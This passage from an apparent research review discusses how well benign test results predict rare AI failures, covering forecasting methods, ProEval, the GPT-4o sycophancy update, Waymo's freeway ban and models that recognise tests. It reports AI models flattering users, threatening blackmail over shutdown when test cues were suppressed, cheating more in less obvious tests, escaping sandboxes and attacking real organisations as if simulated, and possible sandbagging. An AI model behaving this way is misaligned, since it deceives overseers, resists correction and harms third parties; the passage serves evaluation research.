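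These are the worst of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording. They are still hard to reconcile with a function that changes slowly between neighbouring prompts. The two studies are compatible if behaviour has both a broad trend across topics and large local variation. The trend would make neighbours useful for ranking, but the local variation would make any one neighbour unreliable. A Gaussian process could represent this by adding a kernel with a long length scale to one with a short length scale. An analyst who fitted only the trend would get averages over many prompts about right but be far too confident about individual prompts.

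### Forecasting the worst query from the ten riskiest

A developer may see no failures in 1,000 test queries and then serve millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst query in a large deployment would be. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful answer. Two queries that both produced a harmless answer may have had probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and counting failures doesn't capture that difference.

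They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. They then sort the scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. To these ten points they fit a straight line,

log(share of queries scoring ψ or more) = aψ + b,

and ignore the other 990. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1 in 100,000, and turn it back into a probability.

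Suppose the top 1% of test queries begins at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. On the score's scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so it goes from −6 for 100 queries to −4 for 1,000, about −2.7 for 10,000 and about −1.8 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, although the worst test query had a probability of only 0.01%.

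The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so it forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect elicitation scores to follow this pattern, but they don't prove it.

As a baseline, they assumed that the scores follow a bell curve and estimated its mean and standard deviation from all the test queries. They call this the log-normal method, because the assumption implies that −log p is log-normal. On a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 10,000 about 3.9, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore raises the predicted maximum by less than the one before, whereas the straight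 line raises it by the same amount every time.

The main experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. In most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute in a single pass instead of sampling thousands of outputs. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked those for the worst query against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

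| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fitted to all |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold: average error from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Same, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of any harmful output in the deployment: average error from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

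Even the better method is rough, because an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Still, 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were correct to within a factor of ten.

The method also worked outside this setting. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal. Where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, both errors were larger and the gap between them was smaller, at 14 points for the line and 18 for the log-normal.

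### How close this comes to a badly fitted length scale

The log-normal result is the closest empirical parallel to fitting a length scale to calm data. In both cases, the analyst estimates a measure of spread from data that are nearly all unremarkable, then uses it to infer how extreme unseen values can be. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

More data hardly helped the log-normal. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced its error for the worst query by only 0.08 powers of ten, compared with 0.68 for the line. Its forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold got worse. This is probably due in part to the design, because Jones and colleagues made those forecasts only for behaviour rarer than 1 in n, where n is the number of test queries, so a larger test left only rarer and harder cases. Still, 900 more ordinary queries mostly add information about the middle of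 the distribution to the log-normal fit, much as extra readings on the flat side of a cliff hardly change the estimated slope.

The resemblance is limited in three ways. The log-normal does not represent distance between queries, and the new queries are no further from the test set than the old ones were from each other. The log-normal instead mispredicts how high the risk rises when more queries of the same kind are drawn.

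It was also a baseline that Jones and colleagues built for comparison. Evaluators more often just count failures, so the 72% doesn't measure how often real evaluations are too optimistic.

The line fitted to the same queries was too low only 34% of the time and usually too high. Estimates from benign results can therefore be too high or too low. The direction of the error depended on which results the analyst used and what shape of tail the method assumed.

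The line also relies on a smoothness assumption, that unobserved risks continue the trend of the ten highest observed. Suppose the invented example above also had a set of trigger queries that makes up one query in 10,000 and always produces the harmful output. A test of 1,000 queries misses this set 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores are then the same as if it didn't exist. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still 1.7%, although about ten of them will fail every time. Jones and colleagues' forecast is more informative than the zero-failure bound because it makes this additional assumption.

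All of this holds only if the evaluation and deployment distributions are the same. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave distribution changes to later work, noting that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their deployments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, a far smaller increase than from a test set to billions of real queries.

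*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the forecast works better on them. During training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment. A random split gives both parts the same distribution, so the training rewards predictability on more tasks of the same kind. A trained agent could have a very regular tail on those tasks without being more predictable on others.

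### Measuring rare failures instead of extrapolating to them

A forecast's accuracy depends on the elicitation probabilities it starts from, and small probabilities take many outputs to measure. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 outputs, a tester needs tens of thousands of outputs to estimate its probability accurately. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that at the scale of current use, behaviour that developers never observed is likely to become prominent, and adapts methods from statistical physics to study it.

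Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, and sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the copy, so an answer that the copy is 200 times as likely to write counts as 1/200. The average of these weighted counts is an unbiased estimate of the original's failure probability. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

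This gives accurate probabilities for the queries that testers choose. To make predictions about other queries, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment queries. The distribution of risk in the evaluation set predicted well how likely a batch of deployment queries was to contain at least one above a given risk level.

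Nearly all of the remaining queries, which they describe as unseen, are new wordings of requests in the evaluation set. Each request has 25 versions, and the chance that all of them fall in the remaining 70% is about one in 7,500. The result is good evidence about new wordings of known requests. Holding out all the versions of some requests, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with their intent groups, would have been a harder test.

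*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often extreme behaviour occurs across random prompts, rather than across random outputs. The behaviours studied waste compute more than they cause harm: answers of 20,000 tokens or more, and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. The paper uses a small "surrogate" model's embedding to turn random points into 40-token strings, which gives a prompt distribution that can be sampled exactly.

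Their method, RareTrap, estimates the probability that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens in steps. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to get 1,000 whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest one kept, and repeats the selection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, which would have produced about one such answer under direct sampling. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

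Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling in four configurations, and the two agreed. But RareTrap relies on a kind of smoothness, because it finds very long answers by making small changes to prompts whose answers are already rather long. If one prompt set off an endless answer while all slightly different prompts got short ones, it would be as hard for RareTrap to find as for random testing, and the four comparisons don't cover failures that rare.

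### A Gaussian process fitted to other models' results

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies a Gaussian process directly to AI behaviour. It treats a model's failure as an unknown function of the prompt, usually 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and learns the Gaussian process's prior mean and kernel from the results of other models. These earlier models serve the same purpose as the random functions in PACSBO, the safe-search algorithm that estimates roughness from functions that are already known.

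ProEval has two main ways to build the kernel. The first requires earlier models' results on the same benchmark. The prior mean for each question is the share of earlier models that failed it, and the covariance between two questions is the covariance of their results across those models. Suppose two of five earlier models failed question A and the same two failed question B. Both questions then have a prior mean of 0.4 and are perfectly correlated, so if the new model fails A, ProEval predicts with high confidence that it will also fail B. This method doesn't use the questions' wording, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between prompts.

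The second way uses the prompts' wording. A small neural network adjusts each prompt's text embedding to give the prompt a position, and a Matérn kernel turns the distances between positions into correlations. ProEval fits the network's parameters and the kernel's hyperparameters to the other models' results by maximum likelihood, so the fitted length scale reflects how smoothly earlier models' results varied across prompts.

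Both depend on the assumption that the score functions of all the models, including the new one, are draws from a single Gaussian process. Huang and colleagues call this assumption the shared prior. If it holds, ProEval can choose the few questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty in the overall score. On four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the new model, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate.

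The saving comes mostly from the resemblance between models. The first version often needed only one or two questions, and two answers are too few to measure a failure rate to within a point unless the prior was already nearly right. To support the assumption that models resemble each other, Huang and colleagues report that, on two benchmarks, every pair of models they compared tended to fail the same questions.

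The version that relies on wording did much worse. When 1% of the questions were tested, the adjusted embedding estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate more accurately than random sampling on only four of the nine benchmarks, while the version based on other models' answers did so on all nine. So ProEval works best when earlier models have already answered the same questions, and they haven't for most prompts in real use.

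The assumption fails for models that are unlike the rest, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ProEval's own check can flag as an outlier. For this model, the version of ProEval based on other models' answers had a larger error than random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks the model could take. On the professional law questions, for example, the error was 13.7 points, compared with 10.5 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues also tried different pairs of source models for one maths benchmark, and the worst pairs gave an error up to 100 times that of the best.

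ProEval therefore groups models by their results on benchmarks other than the target and learns only from those in the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. This ability to abstain is an advantage over an ordinary evaluation report, and over a fitted length scale, which always produces an error bar. But the rule can detect only differences that have already appeared on other benchmarks.

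### A failure region that earlier models lacked

Suppose a new model fails 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. All 50 are on one topic, and every earlier model passed them. On the other 950, the new model behaves like its predecessors. ProEval's published formulas for the version based on other models' answers show what would happen.

The earlier models' failure scores are all 0 on the 50 questions, so the prior mean and variance for each question are 0, as is its covariance with every other question. The prior therefore gives the new model no chance of failing any of them. ProEval picks the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty, and since testing these 50 would not reduce it, ProEval tests other questions.

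Answers to other questions cannot change this prediction, because their covariance with these questions is zero. Even if a tester ran one of the 50 by hand and entered the failure, the formula would treat it as noise and still predict 0 for all 50. The final estimate of the failure rate would be about five percentage points too low, and its error bar would not account for the missing failures. ProEval's separate search for failures would also miss them, because it considers only questions where a failure looks plausible.

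The abstention rule wouldn't help either. The new model looks ordinary on the other benchmarks, so it joins a large group and ProEval doesn't abstain.

The version that uses wording would do somewhat better, because its kernel gives every prompt some variance and one failure would raise the predicted risk for similar prompts. But when ProEval estimates the failure rate, it chooses questions from their positions, without using the answers, so a surprising failure would not lead to more tests nearby. If the earlier models varied slowly in that area, the fitted length scale would also be too long for a sharp boundary, and the Gaussian process would raise the predicted risk of safe prompts or treat the failure as noise. The failure search does use the answers, but it starts where failure already looks likely, and a region that every earlier model handled well would not look that way. One variant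 of the search also generates new questions topic by topic, and could find the region if it happened to coincide with a topic.

This is the same mistake as fitting a length scale to a calm region, except that here the calm region is a set of other models. An analyst could easily guard against it by setting a minimum variance for every question, or by reserving some tests for questions chosen at random, which is how Bull repaired a search that otherwise never finds the minimum. It takes 59 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a region that covers 5% of the questions, however smooth the earlier models were. In most of its experiments, ProEval tested 1% of the questions, or 10 out of 1,000. It therefore saves samples when the aim is to measure how a new model compares with old ones, but most of that saving disappears when the aim is to find out whether the new model fails in a new way.

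The sixteen models in the study share much of their design, and a maths question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. A shared prior therefore suits them better than it would suit a model with a planted trigger or one whose developer has changed the safety training.

### More of the same inputs, and different ones

The results are encouraging for new inputs from the same distribution as the tested ones. A few outputs per prompt gave nearly the right average failure rate. Neighbouring prompts helped find hidden failures, even across intent groups. The ten riskiest tested queries were enough to forecast the highest risk in a set up to a thousand times as large as the tested one, usually within a factor of ten. Where a method was badly wrong, as the log-normal was, a better method using the same data was available.

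There is little evidence on how well behaviour under one prompt distribution predicts behaviour under another, and what there is suggests large errors. Eshra and colleagues measured the same models under prompt distributions built from different surrogates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced an answer of 20,000 tokens or more for 54.5% of prompts built from its own embedding, but for only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 60, although both sets consist of random 40-token strings that a person might struggle to tell apart. For some other models the order was reversed, so neither distribution was reliably safer. These strings are very different from real requests, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

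ProEval tests a milder change, to a benchmark with no earlier results. A version with an unadjusted embedding beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. On DICES, where models must match human judgements of whether a conversation is safe, its estimate was off by 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for random sampling. ProEval could still test 1% of the new benchmark's questions before giving its estimate, whereas an evaluator who relies on a benign test before release has no results from the new distribution.

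None of these experiments directly tests the comparison, which would mean counting how often intervals fitted to ordinary prompts miss the failure rate on a different, specified set of prompts. The data would not be hard to collect, since Broadwater and Broadwater already have 150 outputs for each of 5,694 prompts and could hold out whole categories of risk instead of single intents.

To address this problem in systems already in use, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on live queries and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. The evaluation distribution then follows the deployment distribution with a short delay. This method would catch a gradual change in what users ask, but not the first queries of a new kind.

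## Observations of deployed systems and of models that recognise tests

Deployed systems receive inputs that no tester chose, so their behaviour can show whether earlier test results were a good guide. Several well-documented failures followed good test results or a long clean record. In some cases, behaviour varied more between situations than the record suggested, and in others, testers had measured the wrong thing.

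### An update with no test for flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Within two days staff could see the problem in early use, and on 28 April they began fully restoring the earlier version.

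OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company ran the model on sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Both sets of results generally looked good, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it.

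In this failure, the company lacked a test that counted flattery as a fault. Rarity and a shifted input mix don't explain it, because the behaviour was common enough for staff to notice in two days and the A/B test sampled real use. Users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, in which case a larger A/B test would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. In Gaussian process terms, the engineer has precisely measured a different function from the one she cares about, and changing the length scale will not correct that.

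The training probably widened the gap. The update added a reward for good user ratings, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval whether or not its answers have improved.

### Driverless cars at a closed freeway lane

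Waymo's driverless taxis fit the comparison better. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) attributes the order to two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

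The crash record and the ban are consistent. According to Waymo, the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody, so part of the cause was again a missing measurement.

The mix of inputs had also changed. Waymo began taking public riders on Los Angeles freeways in mid-November 2025, and FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that the company presented this as building on millions of miles on city streets. Most of the 270 million miles were therefore probably on city streets, where the cars could not encounter closed freeway lanes.

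Waymo's federal recall report in June 2026 described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, as Potter notes, or about one every 20 million miles over 270 million miles. Closures are rare even on freeways, so the more relevant rate for a road worker inside one is how often a car enters a closure it encounters. If the cars had encountered 1,000 closures (an invented number), they would have entered more than 1% of them.

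Three cars drove into the same closure on 5 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, and averaging over all miles hides this variation across inputs.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, returned to freeways in July. The November incidents could mean the repair covered only some kinds of closure, or that it worked on most closures and the cars then met a difficult one. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly after July.

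CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other failures in uncommon conditions: cars passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets or shut down during a power cut. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling over the same period. The long record was therefore good evidence about the average risk of injury, but treating it as evidence that the cars would cope with a closed freeway lane meant assuming too long a length scale.

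### Deployments that nobody writes about

Newspapers and companies report failures but seldom report that a system passed its tests and then behaved as expected. If 100 updates pass their tests and three go wrong in use, a reader of incident reports sees only the three failures. She would see the same three if 50 had gone wrong and nobody had noticed the other 47. Cases like GPT-4o and Waymo therefore show that good test results can precede bad behaviour, but not how often they do.

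The comparison with a fitted length scale predicts that tests err mainly towards optimism. Case reports also can't show whether they do, because a system that behaves better in use than its tests suggested causes no incident to report.

The number of known failures also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts in which a break-in was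 unlikely.

### Forecasts built from real conversations

A fairer comparison would record the forecast before release and check it afterwards, whether or not anything went wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. After the release, the same graders counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

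The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers fewer kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, it had the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

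This counts against a general claim that results on ordinary inputs mislead, because the method that used ordinary conversations did well and the one that used deliberately difficult prompts did badly. But part of the success came from many rates hardly changing from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before the team looked at the outcomes, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the new method. The new method was better mainly for the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed, with the smaller error for 8 of them.

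The largest error was an underestimate, which is the dangerous kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations begun with its predecessor to its replies in conversations from its own users. The difference in conversations accounted for errors by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the live product, such as how the tools worked. Evaluators who match the text of real use therefore also have to match its context.

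They also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. This comes close to testing on one distribution and predicting another. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That increase is modest compared with the factor of nearly 60 that Eshra and colleagues found between two kinds of random string. However, both sets consist of ordinary chats with OpenAI's models, so the result doesn't show how well chats predict what an agent will do.

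Simulations are still unlikely to include rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week.

### How tests differ from real use

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models can tell tests from real use, so a model may behave differently when it is tested. Fitting a length scale to a drone's response to a controller setting avoids this problem, because the drone responds the same way whether or not the flight is a test. Sampling a model doesn't itself change its behaviour. The model computes its reply from its input, so if a test gave it exactly the same input as a real user would, every reply would be as likely in the test as in real use. Most tests don't meet this condition, because their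 inputs are recognisable as tests.

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2. A second copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test, and other monitors looked for signs of recognition in the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
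| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers how someone will check or score the answer | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

In effect, the model's input has one more dimension, with nearly all tests at one end and nearly all real use at the other. If the model behaves differently at the two ends, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. This is the extreme case of Srivastava's trigger set, in which no test input hits a trigger.

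### What a 96% recognition rate means

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure means that little of the evidence comes from a model that doesn't suspect a test. It doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently in all those cases, since a model can mention the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but raises the possibility of a test in 960 of them. If the evaluator assumes that suspicion makes no difference, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. Without that assumption, only the other 40 tests are evidence about an unsuspecting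 model, and the limit is 7.2%. Even that is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing so.

The evaluator also needs to measure how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it suspected one in 96% of real conversations as well, its test results would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that suspicion during deployment is an acceptable side effect if models can't tell tests from deployment. The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that ordinary tests are far from meeting that condition, at least for that model.

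Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

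The fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the same question in another test where newer models behaved better.

A comparison across models weakly suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that recognising a test had shaped the model's choices in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate, yet Opus 5.5 reached outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. However, the audits and the sandbox are different tests, and the comparison covers only three models.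 Anthropic also does little to estimate how much recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction, which is the post's main complaint.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested, or the cues that suggest a test, are better evidence than counts of how often a model suspects one. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that when researchers switched off internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Switching off those patterns may also have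 disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how the unaltered model would treat a real executive.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that changed only the prompt. In a test that offered an easy way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a line chosen because it had seemed revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, Fable 5.2 would cheat about a fifth as often in an obvious test as in a less obvious one.

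Other results point to small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that compliance differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions in only 5 of 25 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The same paper also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A newer model may have both even if an older one had only the first, so reassuring results for older models may not carry over.

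A model's written comments about being tested may be a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which covers some 32,000 runs of six models, the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any recognition in the written reasoning did. These are correlations, but they suggest that a model can respond to the cues of a test without mentioning them. Such comments can also become more common for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, attributes a 30% rise in them mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

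### When a model takes real people for a simulation

Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences. An evaluator might then be tempted to ignore the bad behaviour.

An accident in 2026 showed why that is risky. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

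Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

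Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. An evaluator who discards those failures but keeps the passes in which the model also suspected a test will underestimate the failure rate, no matter how smoothly the model's behaviour varies.

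## What safety assurance can draw from consistent evaluation results

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before seeing how it behaves in use, so the decision depends heavily on test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break one broad claim, such as "this model could not cause severe harm", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Safety engineers call any reason to doubt a step a defeater, and they expect the writers to answer every defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

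If a model does no serious harm in 10,000 random tests, that is evidence that it seldom does serious harm on the kinds of input tested. To claim that it also seldom does serious harm in use, the developer has to assume that its behaviour varies smoothly across inputs. More tests of the same kinds can't justify that assumption.

### Ten thousand clean tests and a missing 2%

Say the tests fairly represent 98% of deployment inputs, and the other 2% are of a kind absent from testing, such as requests that arrive halfway through a long task with access to files. For the 98%, the zero-failure bound gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate. For the 2% the tests give no limit, so every one of those inputs might fail. The upper limit for the whole deployment is therefore

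0.98 × 0.03% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.03%.

In a million uses, that allows about 290 failures on the tested kinds of input and 20,000 on the missing kind. More tests of the same kinds would hardly help, because even a million tests without a failure would lower the overall limit only to 2.0003%. A much lower limit requires an assumption about the missing kind of input.

| Assumed limit on the missing kind's failure rate | Overall upper limit |
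|---|---|
| None (100%) | 2.03% |
| 100 times the limit for the tested kinds (3%) | 0.09% |
| 10 times that limit (0.3%) | 0.035% |
| The same limit (0.03%) | 0.03% |

An evaluator who reports 0.03% for the whole deployment has made the assumption in the last row, perhaps without noticing. The tests lower the limit from 100% to 2.03%, and that assumption lowers it to 0.03%.

Testing the missing kind takes much less work than defending an assumption about it. About 114 clean tests, drawn at random from that kind, would bring the overall limit down to 0.1%. (This uses a 97.5% limit for each group, so that both hold together with 95% confidence.) But the evaluator has to know what is missing and that it makes up 2% of use, because if the share could be 5%, the failure rate could be 5% too.

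### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Some safety cases rely on a model consistently failing at dangerous tasks. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument and challenges it.

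DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both, so DeepMind concludes that it is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. This argument doesn't require showing that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

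DeepMind also lists many of the argument's weak points. The tests may be too hard or too specific, the human results used for comparison are few and noisy, and the model may have underperformed, either deliberately or because the testers did not bring out its full ability. DeepMind considers these weaknesses important but expects the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

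Each member of their six-person team spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used a method from conventional safety engineering and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

One counter-case is DeepMind's set of 11 tests of situational awareness. Nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues count the 11 as about three distinct tests. If the tests were random draws from the situations that matter, which they are not, 11 clean results would give an upper limit of 24% on the share of situations in which the model shows the ability, while three would give 63%. Most of the tests also last a single session, so they can't detect awareness that builds up through memory or a long series of interactions.

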